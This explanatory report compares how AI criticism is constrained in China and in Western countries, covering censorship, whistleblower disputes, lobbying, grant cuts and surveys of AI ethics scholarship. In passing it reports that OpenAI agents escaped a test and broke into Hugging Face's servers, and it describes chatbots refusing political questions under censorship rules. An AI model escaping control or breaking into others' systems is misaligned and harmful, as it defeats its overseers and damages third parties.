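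Lao kept writing. China Digital Times (2025) chose one of her essays, which gives advice on resisting "political depression", as one of the year's most notable in Chinese. None of these accounts mentions Tsinghua punishing her as it punished Xu.

### Which complaints about AI get through

Wang, the human rights researcher, accepts that censors allow much criticism of AI, especially when the critic presents it as a matter of responsible governance. Her examples and those from earlier in the debate fall roughly into the following groups.

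| Topic | Usual treatment | Documented example |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud with faked faces and voices | Tolerated | Lei Jun, the founder of Xiaomi, called for stricter rules in 2025 |
| Jobs lost to AI | Tolerated | People widely discussed the court ruling against a firm that dismissed a worker because of AI |
| Abuse of privacy by companies | Tolerated | Guo Bing sued a wildlife park over face scans in 2019 |
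| Machines escaping human control | Tolerated | Andrew Yao warned of humanity's elimination at WAIC in 2024 |
| Surveillance by the state | Suppressed, at least since 2022 | Lao's posts on health codes and the internet ID |
| Access to foreign AI tools | Suppressed | Censors removed articles urging the government to allow them |

In the tolerated cases, the culprit is a swindler, an employer, a company or a machine, and the government can step in to help, whereas in the suppressed cases the government is the culprit. A scholar can still discuss the dangers of surveillance by writing about a foreign scandal.

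The reason for the ban on asking for foreign AI tools is less obvious, since the request sounds like a consumer's complaint. Some of the deleted articles asked whether China was becoming an "AI island", disconnected from the rest of the world. An author who answers yes is criticising the blocking of foreign websites, which officials count among their security measures. Officials have also been tightening these blocks. According to Chinascope's summary of notices leaked to China Digital Times in April 2026, one notice ordered a complete ban on overseas traffic, including to Hong Kong, for customers of one provincial telecoms network. The security minister's essay of September 2026 treated foreign AI products as a channel for leaks, so an author who calls for access to them is also arguing against the country's spy service.

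Wang does not name the writers of the "AI island" articles, and a deleted article remains available only if somebody copied it in time for an archive such as China Digital Times. Without the originals, it is hard to tell whether the censors objected to the request, to a phrase, or to the number of people sharing it. A third deleted article that she mentions does not fit the table well, because it accuses no official of anything. It warned that widespread use of AI in the creative industries would lower the quality of the work. The state promotes AI throughout the economy, so a censor might have read the warning as an attack on policy. Alternatively, an overcautious platform may have deleted more than it had to.

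Critics of surveillance have few outlets offline either. At a Halloween parade in Shanghai in 2023, witnesses saw police questioning a man dressed as a surveillance camera. The next year, the city confined the celebrations to designated venues.

### Do censors fear criticism or crowds?

The best-known study of Chinese censorship, *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), points to a different dividing line. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts built a system that downloaded posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites before censors could reach them, and later found that about 13 per cent of the posts had disappeared.

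Censors were more likely to delete posts about events with "collective action potential", such as those involving protests, people who had organised protests before, or nationalist causes that had brought crowds into the streets. They deleted these posts whether they attacked the government or supported it. Harsh criticism of leaders and policies was no more likely to be deleted than praise, and angry posts about the one-child policy often stayed up. Censors deleted posts about a rush to buy iodised salt after the Fukushima nuclear accident much more often, because a rumour had moved large numbers of people to act at once. On this account, officials want to prevent people from acting together, but can use criticism to find out about unpopular policies and bad local officials.

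Lao's 2024 posts do not fit this theory well. She criticised a draft policy on which the government had asked for opinions, without calling a meeting or organising a petition. The theory predicts that censors would leave this kind of speech alone.

There are two ways to defend the theory, but the first would leave it able to predict little. It is to say that her comparison with health codes reminded people of real protests. In 2022 officials in Zhengzhou turned the codes of 1,317 bank depositors red to keep them from reaching a protest, according to the journal China Leadership Monitor. Protests against Covid-19 restrictions broke out in several cities later that year. But if a reminder of past protests counts as collective action potential, almost any grievance does.

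The study itself contains a better explanation. King, Pan and Roberts found two exceptions to the tolerance of criticism: pornography and criticism of the censors. An internet ID issued by the police and the CAC would make it easier to identify and silence people online, so criticizing it comes close to criticizing the censors. Calls to open the internet to foreign AI tools might come close too. Facial recognition in the subway is less closely connected to censorship, and Lao's 2019 essay on it was apparently not deleted.

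One professor's experience can't refute a statistical pattern across millions of posts. But the data are from 2011, before Xi took power, and the LeTV directives of 2017 to 2020 suggest that the pattern has shifted. Their headings for Xi covered veiled references and talk about appointments, even if nobody was organizing a gathering. For AI, the finding still explains why people may complain about lost jobs as individuals but have no independent union to join, though it predicts poorly how censors treat criticism of the state's own technology.

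### How vague limits teach people to keep quiet

Self-censorship also enforces the limit, though it is less visible than deletion. In *Amplifying Silence* (2012), Rachel Stern and Jonathan Hassid trace Chinese journalists' and lawyers' reluctance to do work that nobody had forbidden to "control parables", the stories colleagues tell each other after someone gets into trouble. Officials seldom explain a punishment, so people guess what the rule was. Their guess may be broader than anything officials had in mind, and people who never met the punished person then follow it.

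Lao's suspension suits such a parable because people can draw several lessons from it, and a cautious person will follow them all. A young law lecturer who heard about it could conclude that one must not criticise the police ministry, mention health codes, attract 800,000 followers, or speak out in early August, when the Party's leaders hold their summer retreat.

Officials also define some limits too vaguely for anyone to know where they lie. In February 2026 the CAC began a month-long campaign against content that might incite "negative emotions", including anxiety about childbirth (HRIC, 2026). Such content could easily include an honest article about AI and graduate unemployment.

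Even loyal commentators can misjudge what they are allowed to say. Hu Xijin, one of China's best-known nationalist commentators, fell silent for more than a month in the summer of 2024 after praising what he took to be a fundamental change in the Party's policy on private business. His account carried no notice of a ban. Global Voices' *China's top nationalist influencer Hu Xijin silenced for over a month* (2024) quotes another influencer, with 7.7 million followers, who could only guess that Hu had misread the policy and was busy with self-criticism.

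Self-censorship is hard to measure because unwritten articles leave no trace, but journalists sometimes describe it. *China Monitor #3*, a bulletin of the CECC, a US congressional commission on China, cites a reporter at the Beijing News who said that after an exposé about fuel tankers displeased people higher up, the paper stopped writing about readers' complaints on matters of public interest, even when the readers had evidence. It also cites the journalist Li Wei'ao, who counted 10 censored reports among the 43 he had written in a year. Most concerned subjects such as corruption. Vague limits do not silence everyone equally, since Li kept writing while the Beijing News reporter's colleagues largely stopped, though both knew the risks.

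Wang believes criticism like Lao's has become rarer because of what happened to her. The mechanism is plausible, and Stern and Hassid's interviews support it in other professions. But nobody has counted Chinese critics of surveillance before and after 2024, and some may have moved from Weibo to private groups.

### Chatbots inside the limit

The rules on content security hold developers responsible for what their chatbots write, much as platforms are responsible for what their users post. Providers of generative AI must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that the authorities consider a threat to national security or social stability. TC260's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* (2024) turns these duties into numerical requirements. A developer needs a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse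 at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it should not answer.

The model may also refuse no more than 5 per cent of a second set of questions, including some about China's political system, history and national heroes. A developer therefore can't satisfy the CAC with a model that refuses every political question. The model has to give acceptable answers on many political subjects.

*China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (Global Voices, 2025) reports that on certain topics DeepSeek's models work through a "politically correct thought process" and give the official narrative. When HRIC asked Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, to evaluate Xi or the Party, or to explain what happened in China on 4 June 1989, the model avoided the question, but it gave a direct and detailed assessment of Donald Trump. This was a small test by a group that campaigns against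 Chinese censorship, and it included no question about AI policy. A question about the internet ID plan would be a useful addition, because Moonshot needs the approval of the CAC, which helped draft the plan.

Some tools apply the limit even earlier, while a person is still writing. Easy Write is an AI assistant with a proofreader that marks politically sensitive terms along with spelling mistakes. Researchers at People's Daily have said that the newspaper used it to edit coverage of the annual legislative session. The China Media Project tested it on a National Day speech by Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, which Beijing had condemned. Easy Write marked references to the war in Ukraine and to a Taiwanese opposition politician, but not Lai's statement that Taiwan and China are not subordinate to each other, which was the claim least acceptable to Beijing. The proofreader apparently detects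 names better than arguments, so a writer who relied on it would remove harmless names and could still get into trouble over the main point.

Even people who can reach chatbots from other countries do not fully escape these limits. In July 2026 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, published tests of ten leading models, including some from outside China. HRIC reports that the models refused 34 per cent of requests for political criticism involving countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14 per cent for more permissive countries. Some models that readily criticised American or British leaders refused to criticise China's. The Western models among them did not need a Chinese regulator's approval. HRIC suspects that the cause is the training data, because censorship in a country also reduces the material available for models to learn from.

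## What limits the debate in Western countries?

The people who limit the Western debate are mostly employers, funders, companies with secrets to protect and, increasingly since 2025, American officials who control grants, visas and contracts. They can put pressure only on people who depend on them, but in AI that includes many of the people who know the most about the subject. No agency in Washington, Brussels or London deletes essays that criticise AI policy. Platforms in the EU and the UK must remove illegal content, such as terrorist propaganda, but complaining about facial recognition is legal in both.

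### Employers

AI companies review their researchers' papers before publication, as most firms with trade secrets do, and this review can remove criticism as well as protect secrets. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote a paper with colleagues and outside linguists on the harms of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from web text. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and wrote that she would plan her departure if Google didn't tell her. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, while she says it fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored recent work on reducing those harms.

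More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised to staff for the doubts the episode had raised. The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, came out in March 2021 and probably reached far more readers than it would have without the dispute. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had added an extra check for papers on "sensitive topics" and had asked some authors to strike a positive tone. People outside the company cannot tell how much was cut from other papers as a result.

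OpenAI restrained even former employees from criticising it. It paid staff partly in shares, and departing employees who refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement could lose shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk when he refused to sign in 2024. According to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, this was 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

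After journalists published OpenAI's non-disparagement terms in May 2024, the company dropped them and released former employees from them, except where the promise was mutual. AIWI reports that Anthropic also removed such terms from its standard agreements. In June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wanted employees to be able to raise concerns inside the company and in public without retaliation. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) described this as a call on the whole industry. The signatories pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report a crime or a breach of regulations, and that the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

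In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements broke federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley then asked the company in a letter whether it was silencing staff who wanted to talk to federal authorities (Press Herald, 2024). The regulator has not disclosed whether it acted.

A company that gives up such contracts can still restrain its staff in other ways. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on OpenAI employees who wanted to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI, and that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was fit to publish. Earlier that year, OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said managers told him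 he would only have received a warning if he had not written a memo about security. The blogger thezvi repeats this account in *OpenAI #8* but cautions that it may not be true.

### The OpenAI dismissals of 2026

What counts as a leak came into question again in autumn 2026. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

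ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both the company's and the researchers' accounts. OpenAI said that the three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said that managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI reasoning readable by humans and, according to the three researchers' public letter, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Jasmine Wang said that she had opened an executive's email by accident because of an error by OpenAI's IT staff, and had reported it within minutes.

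OpenAI reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research. On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had fired anyone else for talking to safety groups (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). They gave the company until 13 November to answer.

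OpenAI has not published evidence of what the researchers shared, so outsiders can't tell which side is right. A company may have good reasons to dismiss someone who leaks security details, especially after a break-in. But colleagues who want to keep their jobs at OpenAI now have to guess how much contact with an outside evaluator is too much, and they are likely to err on the side of caution, as Chinese journalists do when they hear about a colleague's punishment. The three researchers themselves wrote that the way the company had talked about their dismissals might have discouraged open disagreement about safety.

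### What whistleblower laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law to specifically protect employees of frontier AI developers. Any employee may report a breach of SB 53, such as a false statement about a company's safety plan. Staff responsible for handling critical safety incidents may also report a "catastrophic risk" that breaks no law. Large developers must offer them an anonymous internal channel and report to the board on its use every quarter.

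SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve one of a few listed causes, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that an employee who foresees 49 deaths may have no protection, whereas New York's general law covers a danger to one person. Contractors, who often do the safety testing, have no protection under SB 53. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, though the employee may also sue for damages. According to the San Francisco Public Press, lawmakers weakened several provisions before the governor signed the bill, and cut the fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million.

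By early December 2026, no lawsuit relying on the whistleblower clause seems to have become public, although an employee could have used the anonymous channel or written to the attorney general without outsiders knowing. Three disputes that year show how the law has worked so far, or why it did not apply.

In February the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety plan required. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards applied only to models capable of long-range autonomy and that this model was not, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. Because SB 53 binds companies to what they publish, the group could make its case from published documents. This part of the law has therefore helped outsiders as well as staff.

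Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, sued the company in June 2026. In *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed by his lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, Kim alleges that his supervisor called AI safety "useless" and fired him in September 2025, the week he was due to present his findings on the Grok chatbot's biases to the company's leaders. Because he was fired before California's SB 53 took effect, Kim has to rely on an older state law that protects only reports of illegal conduct. His lawyers therefore have to connect each of his concerns to an existing law. For example, they present his warning that Grok might help someone make a biological weapon as a concern about breaches of arms-control rules.

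The OpenAI researchers were dismissed after SB 53 took effect, but the law might not help them much either. It protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a superior or colleague with power to act, but not reports to METR or a newspaper.

Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would protect whistleblowers who report any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for such laws, consider it the strongest proposal. In June 2026 Grassley and another senator put nearly identical wording into an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended it to contractors. Congress had not passed the amendment when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

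Since 2 August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, as announced in eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. People with a professional link to a developer can also report anonymously, in any EU language, through a secure inbox described in the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. British law has, since the late 1990s, protected workers in any industry who report dangers to health and safety. But the largest Western AI companies employ most of their staff in the United States, where protection is weaker.

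### Money

Company funding can influence academics even when no contract restricts what they say. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, 2021) found that, among computer scientists at four leading North American universities whose funding could be traced, more than half had taken money from large technology companies. It compares this to the tobacco industry's funding of health research. The comparison is suggestive, but the figure shows only who received money, not whether it changed what they wrote, and some funded academics are harsh critics. The pressure is probably greater on the choice of subject, because experiments on the largest models need computing power that few universities can buy and that companies often donate.

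In response, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has asked authors since 2020 to declare their funding and competing interests. The organisers of FAccT, the main conference on fairness in computing, went further in 2021 and suspended Google's sponsorship after Gebru's departure and the firing of her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell.

Companies also lobby the policymakers who would have to act on critics' advice. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on US federal lobbying in 2024, almost seven times its 2023 total. In 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, up by a third from two years earlier. These figures come from public registers and cover all digital policy, so only part of the spending concerned AI.

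American election law also lets AI companies and their investors put pressure on legislators more directly, through campaign spending. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to spend on candidates. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law. Legislators who read about Bores may decide against pursuing an AI bill, though the committees do not stop anyone from speaking. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that backs candidates who favour AI rules. Voters in such races hear a lot about AI, mostly in messages paid for by AI companies or their investors.

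Critics of the companies also face a funding problem, because much of the money for frontier AI safety comes from a few donors, above all Coefficient Giving, the foundation that funds Epoch AI. Coefficient also created CSET, a Washington think tank known for its work on China, and planned to fund more work on AI in both countries, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. Jordan Schneider, the host of that conversation, suggested that donors who focus on threats to human existence pay less attention to cyberattacks or lost jobs. Researchers are free to study call-centre layoffs, for example, but may need to find another funder. Groups publish their donors' names, but nobody has put much effort into reducing the dependence on them.

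### Governments

American officials have changed what research the government is likely to fund. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's computer science, announced that it would not support research on combating "misinformation" that could be used to restrict protected speech. It cancelled more than a thousand grants that spring, many of them on diversity or on false information online. Wired reported in March 2025 that the standards agency NIST had sent outside scientists working with the US AI Safety Institute new agreements that no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" and gave priority to reducing "ideological bias". In June the commerce secretary renamed the institute, as the British government had already renamed its own.

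A US presidential order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology to avoid. This is the Western rule that most resembles China's demand that chatbots uphold "core socialist values", because in both cases the government judges the opinions in a model's answers. But the US order applies only to models the government buys, so a company can sell a different version to everyone else or give up the contract.

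Official attitudes to safety have also changed with events. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official, recalled in the ChinaTalk conversation that Vice-President JD Vance and other senior officials had openly mocked AI safety. He said they began to take it more seriously in spring 2026, after Anthropic briefed them on the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. Grant applicants who had dropped the word "safety" the year before might then have wanted to use it again.

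Researchers have challenged the cuts in court, with mixed results. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco ordered several agencies, including the National Science Foundation, to restore grants to researchers at the University of California. In August a judge in New York refused a similar request from 16 states.

Foreigners who study online speech face a different pressure, because the United States can bar or deport them. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had helped create the EU's law on online platforms. Weeks earlier the European Commission had fined X, Musk's social network, €120 million under that law, partly for denying researchers access to data. Another was Imran Ahmed, whose Center for Countering Digital Hate had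 tested what advice ChatGPT gave to researchers posing as 13-year-olds. Ahmed lived in the United States as a permanent resident, so he risked deportation. He sued, and within days a judge temporarily forbade officials to detain him. Despite the ruling, a foreign doctoral student who studies the same chatbots might choose another subject, even if no official has named her.

Companies can also suffer for disagreeing with the government. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using them, and the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they looked like punishment for Anthropic's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined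 to suspend a related order. Anthropic could afford lawyers and had other customers, but a small supplier would probably have given in to the threat alone.

Scientists with Chinese ties have been under scrutiny for longer, and under both parties. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative against economic espionage. It also prosecuted academics under the programme for failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions, and several of these cases collapsed. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Yu Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, in which 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. The survey covered all the sciences, and people with strong feelings may have been more likely to reply, so the share among AI researchers could be quite different. In March 2025 the FBI searched the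 homes of a Chinese-born computer security professor at Indiana University, and the university dismissed him the same day. Neither the FBI nor the university explained why at the time. Scientists with Chinese ties are among the people best placed to tell each country what the other's engineers are worried about.

### Secrecy and the courts

Critics who are free to speak may still lack information about the most capable AI models. Companies test these models for months before release, or never release them, and outsiders see only what the developer shows to evaluators it chooses. Companies can have a good reason for this secrecy. Anthropic, for example, kept Mythos from the public because people could have used it to break into computer systems. But secrecy also makes it hard to check whether a company tests such models carefully.

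After the break-in at Hugging Face, Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent security failures. Both replied, but the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) said that neither had met the request and that OpenAI had not released its logs. METR published a detailed report on the incident because OpenAI had given METR's investigators access. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that executive branch officials and companies were also keeping secret the safety measures they were working on, and that lawmakers objected to the "ad-hoc" approach.

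Courts sometimes make companies disclose information. When California required developers to publish summaries of their training data, xAI sued, arguing that the law exposed trade secrets and violated its freedom of speech. The judge found that the company had offered generalisations and hypotheticals, and let the law stand while the case went on, according to JD Supra's *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI’s Trade Secret Defense*. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Such a lawsuit may make public internal documents that Congress asked for and did not get.

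Most companies' terms of use for released models forbid attempts to get around the models' safeguards. Safety testers have to do this, and a company may suspend their accounts for it. In March 2024 more than 300 researchers, journalists and others signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbour", a promise not to ban or sue people who test models in good faith. Some companies offer access programmes or exempt certain kinds of security testing, but they decide who qualifies.

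Companies can also use the courts against critics. In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas for documents to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. One went to Encode, a group with three full-time staff that had worked on SB 53. A sheriff's deputy delivered it to the home of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, who said that OpenAI wanted his private messages about the bill. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Calvin accused OpenAI of intimidation. OpenAI replied that it wanted to know who was funding its opponents, and that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side.

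That explanation fits a question about Musk's money much better than it fits a demand for messages about a state law. Calvin refused to hand over the messages and described the subpoena on X, where Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI executive, wrote that the affair did not seem great and that he might be risking his career by saying so. The Midas Project was also subpoenaed, and a few months later it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The subpoena did not silence the group, but an organization that small has to pay a lawyer with money it would otherwise spend on research.

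### Compared with state censorship

The table sets these limits beside Chinese censorship.

| Limit | Who imposes it | Where a critic can contest it | What the critic risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers' rules | A company, on its own staff | Courts or arbitration; the press | Job, shares, a career in a small industry |
| Funders' choices | Companies and foundations, on people who want grants | Mainly the press, since nobody has a right to a grant | Income, or a small group's survival |
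| US government pressure | Officials, on grantees, contractors and foreigners | Federal courts, Congress, the press | Grant or contract; for foreigners, the right to stay |
| Secrecy and subpoenas | Companies, sometimes with a court's help | Courts, the press | Legal costs, loss of access to models |
| Chinese state censorship | Party and state agencies, through platforms and employers | Rarely in court; the state also controls the press | Posts, accounts, a teaching post; for some political writers, prison |

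Limits in Western countries come from many people with different interests, so a researcher whom OpenAI dismisses may find work at a rival, a university or a nonprofit. The table does not show these later outcomes. After Gebru lost her job at Google, she published the paper anyway and founded her own research institute the next year. When Weibo muted Lao Dongyan, by contrast, she could not take her followers to a competitor outside the regulator's reach. Foreigners in the United States have fewer options after a dismissal, because they can lose their visa along with the job, and they need it to work anywhere in the country.

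Some people close to the dismissed researchers think the Western limits amount to serious silencing. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Turner and Scorah (2026), who have worked inside an AI company or helped whistleblowers, argue that under voluntary rules a company shares what it likes and hides the rest. They note that OpenAI's president signed a White House accord on independent evaluation only two days before the company fired the three researchers. Sayidali and colleagues add that a dismissed employee can almost never prove retaliation. Their example is an OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she denies.

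The opposite view is that Western debate is open, because the public knows so much about disputes inside AI companies. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026 and explained their reasons publicly. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes leading researchers in open revolt against their own companies. The three people OpenAI dismissed published their letter within days, and reporters, members of Congress and staff at rival companies all took it up. Chinese censors would have deleted a comparable letter about a ministry, if anyone had dared to post it. Publicity has also changed companies' behaviour. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms because of news coverage, before any court or regulator had ruled on them.

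This is good evidence that Western employers and officials have had little success in suppressing opinions. It is weaker evidence that they fail to suppress facts, because the famous cases are the ones that got out, often thanks to people with savings, reputations and other job offers. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. According to the House Democrats, who cite the New York Times, the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it answered Casar's first letter at the end of August. Journalists uncovered them only after the agents had broken into another company's servers.

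## What do ethics scholars in China and the West write about?

Scholars in China and in Western countries write about many of the same harms from AI, and privacy is among the most common topics in both places. Chinese scholars differ most clearly in whom they criticise. They take most of their examples of bad AI from American companies and seldom discuss their own government's use of the technology.

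Much of the evidence for this comes from *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (Zhu, 2022), a study of Chinese journal articles by a researcher at the University of Turku in Finland. Zhu searched CNKI, the main Chinese database of academic papers, for the phrase "AI ethics" (人工智能伦理) between 2011 and 2020, and included only journals in a selective social science index. Zhu then removed 66 of the 328 results because they were about something else, read the remaining 262 line by line, and labelled every passage that named an ethical problem, a real case, a remedy or an existing guideline.

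The review spans ten years, but 289 of the 328 articles came out in 2020 and only three before 2019. Nearly all the authors worked at public universities, and only seven of the 262 articles had an author from the natural sciences or engineering. The review therefore shows what Chinese philosophers, lawyers and social scientists wrote in about two years, before ChatGPT was released.

| Problem | Count | What the scholars had in mind |
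|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 99 | Misuse of personal data, including by surveillance |
| Equality | 95 | Online shops that charge customers different prices; unequal access to AI; monopolies |
| Human agency | 88 | Whether AI could be a moral agent or overtake people |
| Responsibility | 58 | Whom to blame when a driverless car crashes |
| Security | 50 | Malfunctions, arms races, propaganda by hostile powers |
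| Freedom | 49 | Feeds that show people only what they already like |
| Autonomy | 42 | People who can no longer manage without AI |
| Unemployment | 41 | Jobs lost to machines |
| Legality | 39 | AI's place in criminal and intellectual property law |
| Transparency | 37 | Algorithms whose reasoning nobody can follow |

Privacy ranks first, which is hard to reconcile with the view that Chinese people do not care about it. The row on freedom is more surprising, because very few of these scholars used the word "freedom" (自由). They described their worries about surveillance as a privacy problem. That may be ordinary academic usage, but "privacy" is also the safer word, since companies can violate it as well as the state.

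The scholars wanted binding rules. Of the 166 articles that proposed remedies, 73 proposed reforms such as ethics committees, audits and penalties, 69 proposed new laws, 52 ethical principles and 23 international cooperation. The scholars looked mainly to Europe for models, citing the EU's data protection law 43 times and its ethics guidelines 40 times. They mentioned Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from a science-fiction story, 37 times and the Chinese government's 2019 principles 21 times.

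### Famous foreign cases and a missing government

Fewer than half of the articles (120) discussed any real case. Google led with 41 mentions, followed by Facebook with 32 and Microsoft with 21. The most-mentioned Chinese company was ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, with 8, ahead of the dating-app company Momo (7) and the search engine Baidu (5). Zhu points to Chinese scandals that scholars could have used, such as the 2016 death of Wei Zexi, a student who had tried a cancer treatment he found through Baidu, or the headbands that monitored schoolchildren's brainwaves. Scholars wrote very little about facial recognition for state surveillance or about social credit systems.

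Zhu suggests that authors may avoid domestic cases to stay out of trouble, or that journals may reject articles that contain them, but does not choose between the two explanations. Zhu supports the first by quoting a censored essay by Lao Dongyan, the critic of facial recognition, on how unwelcome critical intellectuals had become.

A third explanation is that the foreign cases were more famous, and Zhu's numbers lend it some support. AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the world's best Go players, accounts for 28 mentions, though it caused little scandal. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which began posting racist abuse within a day of its launch, accounts for 19. The robot Sophia, which received Saudi citizenship, accounts for 15, and its maker, which Zhu counts as foreign, has its headquarters in Hong Kong. The six most-cited foreign companies have 128 mentions against 20 for the Chinese ones,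 but leaving out these three cases cuts the foreign total to about 66 and the ratio from more than six to one to roughly three to one. European scholars who write about Google are also criticising a foreign company, and people don't generally take that as a sign of fear.

Fame explains the rest less well, since Wei Zexi's death was one of the biggest Chinese news stories of its year and China's surveillance cameras were famous everywhere. The search may have missed some articles about the government, because a law professor can write a whole article on police cameras without using the phrase "AI ethics". But caution is probably the main reason so few articles discuss the government, because the journals show much the same pattern as online censorship, with a few criticisms of Chinese companies and hardly any of the state.

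When a published article is cautious, readers cannot tell from the article whether the caution came from the author or the editor. Chinese journals need an officially approved sponsor, so editors have jobs to protect too, and authors who know what editors reject will not submit it. Comparing what the same professors publish in journals and on their own WeChat accounts would help to distinguish the author's caution from the editor's.

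### After 2020, and beside Western work

The closest thing to an update is a University of Helsinki master's thesis, *Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics* (Jiang 2025), which compared 844 articles by scholars in China with 598 English-language articles by scholars in the EU, all from 2015 to 2024. Jiang used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to label whether each article discussed each of 29 topics, and checked its labels against hand labels for 78 articles.

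Privacy and human autonomy were common concerns in both regions. Chinese scholars put more weight on security, legislation and AI that escapes control, while European scholars put more on fairness, transparency and human oversight. Since 2020 the Chinese articles have paid more attention to privacy, fairness and transparency, though they less often call these "human rights".

These results agree with Zhu's on privacy and law, but small differences between the regions are unreliable. The model did worst on Chinese social science articles from 2020 to 2024, which make up 568 of the 844 articles. Its average score on them was 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement with the human labels and Jiang considered 0.65 good. Social scientists wrote 84 per cent of the Chinese articles and 45 per cent of the European ones, so some of the gap between China and Europe may be due to discipline rather than region.

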